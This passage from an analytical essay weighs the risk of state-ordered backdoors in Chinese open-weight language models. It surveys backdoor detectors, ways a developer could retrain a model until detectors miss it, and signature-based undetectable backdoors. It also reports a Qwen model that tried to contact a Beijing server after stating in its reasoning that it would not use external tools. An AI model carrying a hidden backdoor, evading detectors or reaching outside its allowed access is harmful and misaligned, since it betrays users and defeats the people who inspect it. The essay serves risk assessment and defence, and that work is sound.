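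CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model, a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's responses, and it often showed even stronger biases than R1. Unlike the backdoors in the distillation experiments described earlier, the political bias passed to a model trained only on its teacher's text, which suggests a broad tendency in R1's writing rather than a hidden link to specific triggers. The comparison is only suggestive, because DeepSeek's training text may have included the sensitive subjects, while the text in the experiments didn't include the trigger.

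Booz Allen Hamilton's finding of less secure code for apparent US government users is similar to CrowdStrike's but doesn't replicate it, because Booz Allen varied who the user seemed to be. It is more worrying in one way, because political training about Tibet or Falun Gong wouldn't obviously explain it. DeepSeek's training data could settle whether R1 was sabotaged. Examples that paired such topics with deliberately flawed code would point to sabotage, while ordinary political training with no such examples would support CrowdStrike's explanation.

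### How researchers look for backdoors

Some researchers have built tools that search for backdoors directly. The largest public effort was TrojAI, which IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. Government scientists trained large numbers of models, put backdoors into about half of them, and challenged university and company teams to identify those with backdoors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods.

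Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the examiner has similar clean and compromised models to compare. Nobody outside DeepSeek has both clean and compromised copies of R1.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour, using software to search for an input that reliably makes the model do something strange. Examiners assume that a planted trigger will work far better than anything that arises by accident. The method is slower but was arguably the programme's most successful, especially as the models got larger.

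BAIT, one of the best tools for finding backdoors in language models, looks for the planted answer instead of the trigger. When a model has been trained to respond to a trigger with one fixed sentence, each word of that sentence strongly predicts the next, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every word in the model's vocabulary as a possible first word and looks for a sentence that the model completes with unusual confidence.

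Researchers often score backdoor detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen compromised model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. BAIT averaged 0.98 on 125 language models, while older methods averaged 0.61. In TrojAI's language-model round, the best detectors scored 1.

Those scores depended on how reliably the backdoors worked. To enter the language-model round, a backdoor had to succeed more than 95 percent of the time. The evaluators later took the four detectors with perfect scores and ran them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. In the worst case, a detector did roughly as badly as guessing. Detectors held up better in an earlier test on question-answering models, where AUC typically fell by less than 0.05. Detecting unreliable backdoors matters because a state might accept one, especially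 for wartime sabotage.

Detectors also raise false alarms on clean models. A model can accidentally learn a misleading shortcut from its training data, such as always associating cows with grass, and a detector may mistake the shortcut for a backdoor. If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, R1's behaviour is an accident of this kind. Reese and colleagues say that false alarms remained a problem throughout the programme, and that the programme didn't cover models with more than seven billion parameters. R1 is almost 100 times that size.

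### Microsoft's scanner and newer methods

*Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner Microsoft built for open-weight language models, which can be used without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance. Language models memorize parts of their training text, and compromised models seem to memorize the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner prompts the model with the special markers that normally separate the turns of a conversation, which can make the model repeat some of those examples, including the trigger.

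The scanner then cuts the leaked text into fragments and tests each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger makes the model focus on it and largely ignore the rest of the prompt. It also makes the output much less random, because the model has learned to give a set response. Parts of a trigger often work as well as the whole, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger.

Matsuoka reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 compromised models, or 88 percent, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still have about a 5 percent chance of clearing all 13. These rates apply only to backdoors that produce a fixed response. For models that wrote insecure code, which is the more likely choice for espionage, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six cases.

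*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) raises a further doubt about whether compromised models leak their triggers. The researchers made a model with a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than to a fixed phrase. They had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. Their detection method, which compares the suspect model with another one, flagged that text as unusual. But the text only hinted at the trigger's subject and wouldn't have activated the backdoor.

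Other researchers study a model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes while reading an input. The TrojAI evaluators recorded this activity in 40 language models for inputs with and without a known trigger. They used the average difference between the two groups as a simple test of whether a backdoor was about to act, and the test achieved an average AUC of 0.935. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, describes a more detailed analysis of models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers could identify the inputs with the trigger almost perfectly and, in some cases, suppress the switch.

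Both teams already knew the trigger, which a company examining a Chinese model wouldn't know. Matsuoka describes similar tests, built without the trigger, that detected activated backdoors with an AUC above 0.99. Such a test could run alongside a model and raise an alarm when a backdoor activates, but a buyer couldn't use it to find out beforehand whether the model has one.

| Method | Tested on | Result | Condition |
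|---|---|---|---|
| **BAIT** | 125 language models, about half of them compromised | AUC of 0.98 | The backdoor produces a fixed sentence |
| **Best TrojAI language-model detectors** | 12 models with less reliable backdoors | In the worst case, roughly as bad as guessing | The teams built the detectors for backdoors that work over 95% of the time |
| **Microsoft's scanner** | 54 models | Caught 36 of 41 compromised models; no false alarms in 13 clean ones | The backdoor produces a fixed response, and the examiner has the weights |
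| **Microsoft's scanner, insecure code** | 6 models | Working trigger recovered in most | The examiner has the weights |
| **TrojAI test of internal activity** | 40 models | Average AUC of 0.935 for spotting an active backdoor | The examiner knows the trigger |

In most of these tests, the people who planted the backdoors weren't trying to evade the particular detector being tested. But a TrojAI team from Indiana University worked out why trigger inversion succeeds against many models, then devised a way of planting backdoors that evades it. Matsuoka notes that an attacker could also train a model to ignore near-misses of its trigger, which would remove one of the clues that Microsoft's scanner relies on. A developer working for a state could run every published detector on its own model and keep retraining until none of them found anything. An examiner who later ran the same tools would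 learn very little from a clean result, and would do better with a method that the developer hadn't seen.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Better detectors may never find every backdoor. In 2022 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that, in certain models, someone can plant backdoors that no test can detect in a practical amount of time. The proof depends, as modern encryption does, on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve in practice.

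One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Let f be a model with no backdoor that sorts inputs into categories. The saboteur builds a second model, f′, which checks whether an input x contains a valid signature. If it does, f′ gives the answer the saboteur wants. Otherwise it gives f(x), which is f's answer. An examiner without the secret key can't produce a valid signature, so any input the examiner can find will get the same answer from both models. With images, the saboteur can hide the signature in pixel changes too small to see.

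This protects the backdoor from someone who can only try inputs, such as a customer of a hosted service. Someone with the weights might find the part of the model that checks signatures. Goldwasser and her colleagues gave another construction that withstands full inspection, but it works only for some simple models that start with a layer of random numbers. The saboteur chooses numbers that hide a backdoor but look random, and distinguishing them from truly random ones would require solving one of the hard problems.

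Neither proof carries over directly to a model like R1. Training adjusts weights throughout a language model, so the saboteur can't hide the secret in a layer of random numbers that training leaves alone. Ordinary data poisoning also wouldn't teach a model to verify digital signatures. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) discusses a further difficulty, which is that letters can't be changed imperceptibly the way pixels can. The paper therefore assumes a method of hiding a signal in text without changing its apparent meaning. That makes an undetectable backdoor in a language model conceivable in theory, but it doesn't show that a developer could build one into a competitive model.

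Such a backdoor would also be awkward to use. A valid signature wouldn't turn up by accident in a ministry's files, so Chinese intelligence would have to get the model to read a specially written text. A natural trigger, such as the name of the ministry's software project, avoids that problem, but the proof no longer applies because an examiner who thinks of the name can try it.

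## How much the argument proves

A Chinese developer that received a secret order to plant a backdoor would probably find it hard to refuse. But someone deciding whether to run a model needs to know the probability that the state gave such an order for that particular release and got a working backdoor as a result. Legal compulsion raises that probability less than people who quote Article 7 tend to assume.

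### Three probabilities

A release contains a working state-ordered backdoor only if the state seeks one in that release, the developer complies, and the result works and stays hidden until the state needs it. The chance of all this is a product:

P(working backdoor) = P(seeks) × P(complies | seeks) × P(works | seeks and complies)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(complies | seeks) is the chance that the developer would comply if the state sought a backdoor. The state's legal power is one reason to set this probability high. The formula leaves out the value of the model's targets because that value affects how much damage a backdoor could do, not whether one exists.

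The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody knows the true values. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the state seeks a backdoor in a given release, and a 50 percent chance that a backdoor works if the developer tries to plant one. A user who thinks the developer is as likely to refuse as to comply would put the chance that the state gets a working backdoor at 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5 percent. The user then reads about Article 7 and the pressure on companies that refuse, and raises the chance of compliance to 95 percent. The result almost doubles to 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.0095, or 0.95 percent, but even certain compliance would raise it only to 1 percent.

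The chance that the state seeks a backdoor could vary much more. If it is 20 percent instead of 2 percent, the total rises from 0.95 to 9.5 percent. If it is 0.2 percent, the total falls to just under 0.1 percent. Reasonable people could accept any of these estimates, because the state has motives both for planting a backdoor and for leaving the models alone, and no public evidence settles which are stronger.

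The law could also raise the other two probabilities a little. An agency that expects companies to obey may ask for backdoors more often, and the secrecy duty may help a backdoor stay hidden. If the user raises the chance that the agency seeks a backdoor to 3 percent and the chance that the backdoor works to 60 percent, the overall probability reaches about 1.7 percent. But those increases are guesses about how the agency behaves, and the statute's text doesn't establish them.

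The legal argument should most affect someone who initially believes that Chinese developers would almost always refuse. Raising the estimated compliance rate from 5 to 95 percent multiplies the total by 19. But few specialists start with that belief. Even Daum, who reads Article 7 very narrowly, thinks a direct request from a security agency would be hard to resist.

These figures are for one release. If 100 Chinese releases each had an independent 0.5 percent chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that at least one did would be about 39 percent. The chances wouldn't be independent, because one decision in Beijing could lead to many orders or to none. Still, a government can reasonably worry about the whole country's exposure even if a company that uses one model has little to fear.

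### What a test result changes

Suppose the user at 0.95 percent runs a test that catches 30 percent of such backdoors and never raises a false alarm, and the test finds nothing. If p is the probability before the test and d is the share of backdoors it catches, then

P(backdoor | clean result) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The numerator is the chance that the model has a backdoor and the test misses it. The denominator is the chance of a clean result, whether or not the model has a backdoor. The fraction is 0.00665 / 0.99715, or about 0.67 percent. When p is small, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor by roughly the share of backdoors that the test detects.

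A test that caught 88 percent of backdoors, as Microsoft's scanner did with those that produce a fixed response, would cut the estimate to about 0.11 percent. But d has to be the detection rate for the kind of backdoor a state would plant. If the developer had retrained the model until that scanner found nothing, d would be close to zero and the estimate would stay near 0.95 percent.

False alarms matter more than they might seem to because most models are probably clean. If the test also flags 5 percent of clean models, an alarm raises the estimated chance that a model is compromised from 0.95 percent to only about 5.4 percent. The user should take the alarm seriously, but the model is still much more likely to be clean than compromised.

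A possible warning sign appeared in October 2026, when Cohere, a Canadian AI developer that competes with Alibaba, was testing Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a system without internet access. According to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, Cohere asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it wouldn't use external tools, but then tried to send a test string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. This happened in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, but Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million actions a week could see up to 100 attempts in that time.

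Outside researchers suggested an innocent cause. Alibaba probably trained the model in thousands of practice environments, and if those routinely stored files on Alibaba's servers, the model could have learned to do the same, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. In *Closing in on Mythos 5*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, writes that several security companies later reproduced the behaviour and each thought an accident more likely, though none ruled out a backdoor. One of them, Zenity Labs, examined the model's related attempts to contact an Alibaba server in Singapore and found no clear trigger.

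The finding is weak evidence of state sabotage. An intelligence service that wanted to steal files would be unlikely to have the model send placeholder text at unpredictable moments to an address anyone can trace to Alibaba. But the finding weakens the assurance that a downloaded model sends nothing to its developer. That assurance holds only if the user's network blocks such attempts, which it should do whatever their cause.

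### The law covers every Chinese developer

One objection to the argument from legal compulsion is that it doesn't help us tell a compromised model from a clean one. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are all subject to the National Intelligence Law. If one of 20 Chinese models contains a backdoor and nobody knows which, each has a 5 percent chance of being the compromised one. Reading the law doesn't change that probability, because the law applies equally to all 20.

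A defender of the argument can reply that information about a group is still useful. Insurers charge young drivers more without knowing which of them will crash. Similarly, the law could be a reason to rate Chinese models as riskier than others even if it gives no basis for ranking those models against each other.

The reply is sound, so the objection defeats a claim that a particular model is compromised, but not a claim that Chinese models carry more risk on average. However, insurers have accident records for young and older drivers, and nobody has a comparable record of backdoors in Chinese and non-Chinese models. The two groups of models also overlap. The House Homeland Security Committee chairmen warn that people can adapt and rename a Chinese model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, so a buyer who avoids Chinese brands may still be running one.

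### Other states have similar powers

The argument also seems to prove too much. American, British and Australian law all give the state ways to demand secret technical help. If the mere possibility of compulsion were enough reason to reject a model, a cautious user would have to reject models from those countries too.

The usual reply is that an American developer has a better chance of refusing. Suppose it would comply with 30 percent of such orders and a Chinese developer with 95 percent. All else being equal, the Chinese model would be about three times as likely to contain a state-ordered backdoor.

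But other things are rarely equal, because states take more interest in some users than in others. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that China seeks a backdoor aimed at Taiwanese ministries and a 0.5 percent chance that the United States does. If the chance that the backdoor works is still 50 percent, the Chinese model carries a risk of 4.75 percent and the American model less than 0.1 percent. For an Iranian ministry, the two chances of seeking a backdoor might be reversed, since Iran was one of Crypto AG's customers. The American model would then carry a risk of 1.5 percent and the Chinese model about 0.24 percent, even though American law protects the developer better.

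A defender of the argument can consistently accept this and advise users to be wary of any supplier that a hostile or indifferent state could direct. Some institutions are similarly cautious about American companies. In November 2026, Estonia's Supreme Court ruled out voting by mobile device in the 2027 parliamentary election. According to ERR's *Estonia's top court overturns decision to allow mobile device voting* (2026), the case concerned dependence on Google and Apple, and the court didn't require the risks to have materialized. It also considered the benefit of mobile voting marginal.

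The reply makes the argument consistent, but it also makes the relationship between the state and the user more important than the statute. A Taiwanese ministry has good reason to avoid Chinese models, and would have much the same reason if China had never passed the National Intelligence Law.

### Coercion without a statute

Many specialists think the Chinese state could compel a developer without any statute. If threats to licences and careers already make compliance 90 percent likely, and the law raises that to 95 percent, the total risk in the original example rises from 0.90 to 0.95 percent, and the law is responsible for only a small part of it. Carlsson notes that clearer legislation gives foreigners more insight into the state's demands. Foreigners may have become more worried after 2017 because they could now read the duty in the law, not because companies had become more obedient.

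A defender of the argument can rely on that pressure instead. Remler goes beyond the statute when he writes that in China's system "any company can function as an instrument of state power".

Recent events offer some evidence of how companies respond to the state. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson report that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had weaker offensive abilities. If the proposal was the reason, the companies changed their products before any ban took effect. But American developers have also restricted their most capable hacking models. These changes were public and made the models less dangerous, so a company willing to make them might still resist an order to secretly betray its customers.

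The law may also do more than add a threat. A manager can cite it when colleagues ask why they should cooperate, and it makes disclosure an offence. Still, the objection is right that quoting Article 7 adds little for someone who already believes the state can obtain cooperation without it.

### Backdoors from other sources

A dishonest employee could plant a backdoor without any state involvement, and so could an outsider who slips documents into the training data. Fedasiuk reports that by April 2025 the security firm Protect AI had found more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. That July, another firm, Pillar Security, disclosed a way to hide malicious instructions in a format used by 1.5 million model files. Suspicious files aren't necessarily malicious, and neither figure counts backdoors in weights, but both problems exist regardless of the developer's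 nationality.

The larger the risk that Chinese and American models share, the weaker the argument. Suppose the risk of a state-ordered backdoor is 0.95 percent in a Chinese model and 0.3 percent in an American one. If employees and outsiders add 0.2 percentage points to each, the totals are 1.15 and 0.5 percent, and the Chinese model is more than twice as risky. If they add 5 points to each, the totals are 5.95 and 5.3 percent, and the country of origin hardly matters.

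A defender of the argument can answer that a state would be a more dangerous attacker. It could have the developer harden the backdoor against later training, then wait years to use it. An honest company can also investigate a dishonest employee and warn its customers, while a company acting on state orders would try to prevent both. These are good reasons to expect a state-ordered backdoor to do more damage, but not to think one is more likely. A buyer who checks only where a model comes from would also miss backdoors that no state ordered.

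### When a small probability is enough

The best reply to all four objections is that people who protect important systems make decisions without waiting for proof of sabotage, by considering how much they could lose and whether the supplier could refuse an order to harm them. If two suppliers are equally good, a grid operator should choose the one that is freer to refuse, since the operator gives up nothing by doing so.

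When the choice does cost something, the operator can compare the cost with the expected loss. Let p be the chance that the model contains a working backdoor, q the chance that someone uses it against this user, and L the loss if they do. The expected loss is p × q × L, so if another model costs an extra amount c, switching is worthwhile when p is greater than the break-even probability, c / (qL). The table uses invented figures for three users.

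| Use | Loss if attacked (L) | Chance of attack, given a backdoor (q) | Extra cost of another model (c) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Power-grid controller** | $1 billion | 20% | $200,000 | 0.1% |
| **Coding assistant at a payroll software company** | $20 million | 5% | $8,000 | 0.8% |
| **Homework aid** | $10,000 | 0.1% | $100 | None |

At a 0.5 percent chance of a backdoor, the grid operator's expected loss is $1 million, so paying $200,000 to avoid the model makes sense. The student's expected loss is five cents. Even if the student knew the model contained a backdoor, the expected loss would be only $10, less than the cost of switching.

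The legal argument changes the decision only for the payroll company, which should keep the Chinese model if the estimated chance of a backdoor is 0.5 percent and switch if it is 0.95 percent. If a test that catches 30 percent of backdoors then finds nothing, the higher estimate falls to 0.67 percent and the company should keep the model. The grid operator and the student can decide without settling what Article 7 means.

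This calculation assumes that the other model has no backdoor. If that model has a 0.3 percent chance of having one, switching reduces the risk from 0.95 to 0.3 percent, or by 0.65 percentage points. That reduction is too small to justify the extra cost for the payroll company, but it still easily justifies switching for the grid operator. The operator could also reduce the possible loss by putting an independent check on dangerous commands.

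Defenders of the argument often add that a state's intentions can change faster than users can replace its technology. This point is strong for hosted services and network equipment that receives regular updates, but weaker for downloaded weights. A government that later turns hostile can't alter a file the user has saved, although it could exploit a backdoor already in the file or put one in the next release.

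Avoiding Chinese models can also have drawbacks other than higher prices. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, describes how the company ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware instead and finished in hours what would usually take days. He opposes an outright ban on foreign open-weight models, arguing that they are cheap, useful for defence, and able to run on a company's own machines. He doesn't discuss backdoors, but his example shows that a user may have a good reason to accept some risk.

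Fedasiuk also opposes a general ban, which he thinks would be unenforceable and would hurt American developers. He wants disclosure rules for ordinary customers and a stricter standard for federal contractors and others who handle sensitive government information. His proposal fits the idea that caution should depend on the stakes, but the stricter standard prohibits models that process data on servers within an adversary's reach, so a contractor could still download and run Chinese weights, along with any backdoor in them.

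### Judging a supplier by its position or its conduct

Governments and courts disagree about whether to judge a supplier by what its home state could make it do or by what it has done. The House chairmen favour acting on what the state could compel. They write that AI developers increasingly "answer to Beijing", and they compare them with the Chinese drone maker DJI and with Huawei, whose equipment Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison shows that removing a technology late is expensive, but it is not evidence that either company sabotaged its products.

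The cost of removing installed equipment can support either side of the argument. Udinmwen (2026), in *Europe's telecom operators warn Huawei ban could cost tens of billions more*, reports a dispute over an estimate that replacing Chinese network equipment in Europe would cost €40 billion, about four times what the European Commission had acknowledged. A buyer who hasn't yet chosen a supplier can avoid that cost by being cautious now, while an operator that already depends on the equipment has reason to demand better evidence before removing it.

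Estonia's telecommunications rules use the argument from compulsion. Just Security's *Cybersecurity Meets Geopolitics at Top EU Court* explains that the authorities apply 12 criteria to a manufacturer, including whether it is subject to state authority without independent judicial control. They used this approach to limit how long the mobile operator Elisa Eesti could keep using Huawei equipment. Elisa argued in court that the authorities had not shown that a risk existed, how likely it was, or what damage it could cause.

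The Estonian court referred the dispute to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). One of that court's legal advisers, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, gave a non-binding opinion in March 2026. According to the CJEU's summary, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026), a member state may exclude equipment because of who made it, but not on "a general suspicion". The authorities have to assess how the operator would use the equipment and what risks follow from that use. Just Security adds that the assessment has to cover the equipment's function, location and importance in the network.

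ECO's *Justiça europeia contradiz a proposta do Regulamento da UE sobre Cibersegurança* (2026) presents Ćapeta's opinion as demanding concrete evidence and rejecting restrictions based on generic suspicion. That goes further than the court's own summary, under which a government needn't prove that the manufacturer has misbehaved. Under Ćapeta's approach, a government could probably keep a supplier out of a network's most sensitive parts because of what might go wrong there, but would find it harder to justify banning everything the supplier makes.

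A second non-binding opinion, about companies excluded from public contracts in Lithuania, is stricter. According to Mondaq's *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Strict Safeguards For National Security Exclusions*, the threat must be real, present, sufficiently serious and relevant to the specific contract. The exclusion must also last for a set period and be reviewed regularly. Under this approach, a government might be able to bar an AI model from controlling a power station but not from translating tourist brochures. The judgment in Elisa's case was still pending in September.

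Huawei wants governments to look at conduct. *Procesul Huawei împotriva statului român a fost suspendat* (Moise, 2026) reports that the company is challenging its exclusion from Romania's 5G networks, arguing that the government relied on no objective assessment or concrete findings about the company's activities. A Bucharest court suspended the case in July to wait for the European ruling. In the American dispute over Anthropic, Judge Lin similarly refused to infer that a supplier was likely to commit sabotage just because it could tamper with an update.

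Both approaches have a serious weakness. A government that demands evidence of misconduct may get it only after the damage is done, as Crypto AG's customers did. If it instead considers only the home state's power, a supplier cannot clear itself, because even a perfect record doesn't change the laws that bind it. Ćapeta avoids the worst of both problems by assessing the particular use. Her approach also comes closest to the calculation above, in which the amount of evidence a user needs depends on the stakes.

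### What would change the estimate

Some findings would be much more informative than another reading of Article 7.

| Probability | Findings that would raise it | Findings that would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| **The state seeks a backdoor** | A leaked order to a developer; a confirmed state backdoor in another Chinese model | Internal documents in which officials reject the idea as too risky; proof that sensitive Chinese offices run the same files as foreigners |
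| **The developer complies** | Testimony from an engineer who carried out an order; a company punished for refusing one | A company that refuses a security agency and keeps its licences; a court that upholds a refusal |
| **The backdoor works** | An experiment on a full-size model in which a backdoor survives a customer's training without harming performance | Detectors that catch backdoors built to evade them; training records that let outsiders rebuild the model and compare it |

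A confirmed state backdoor in one Chinese model would be evidence about all the others. If it raised the chance that the state seeks a backdoor in any given release from 2 to 20 percent, the estimated chance of such a backdoor in an unrelated Chinese model would rise from 0.95 to 9.5 percent. But before attributing a backdoor to the state, investigators would have to rule out a mistake, a dishonest employee and an outside poisoner. As with R1, the best places to look would be the training data and any records of who asked for harmful examples.

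The lack of such findings so far should lower the estimate only a little. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese developers withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no policies to protect whistleblowers. Z.ai used to keep a public list of security flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found. It has since removed the list and says it will publish future findings through state databases.
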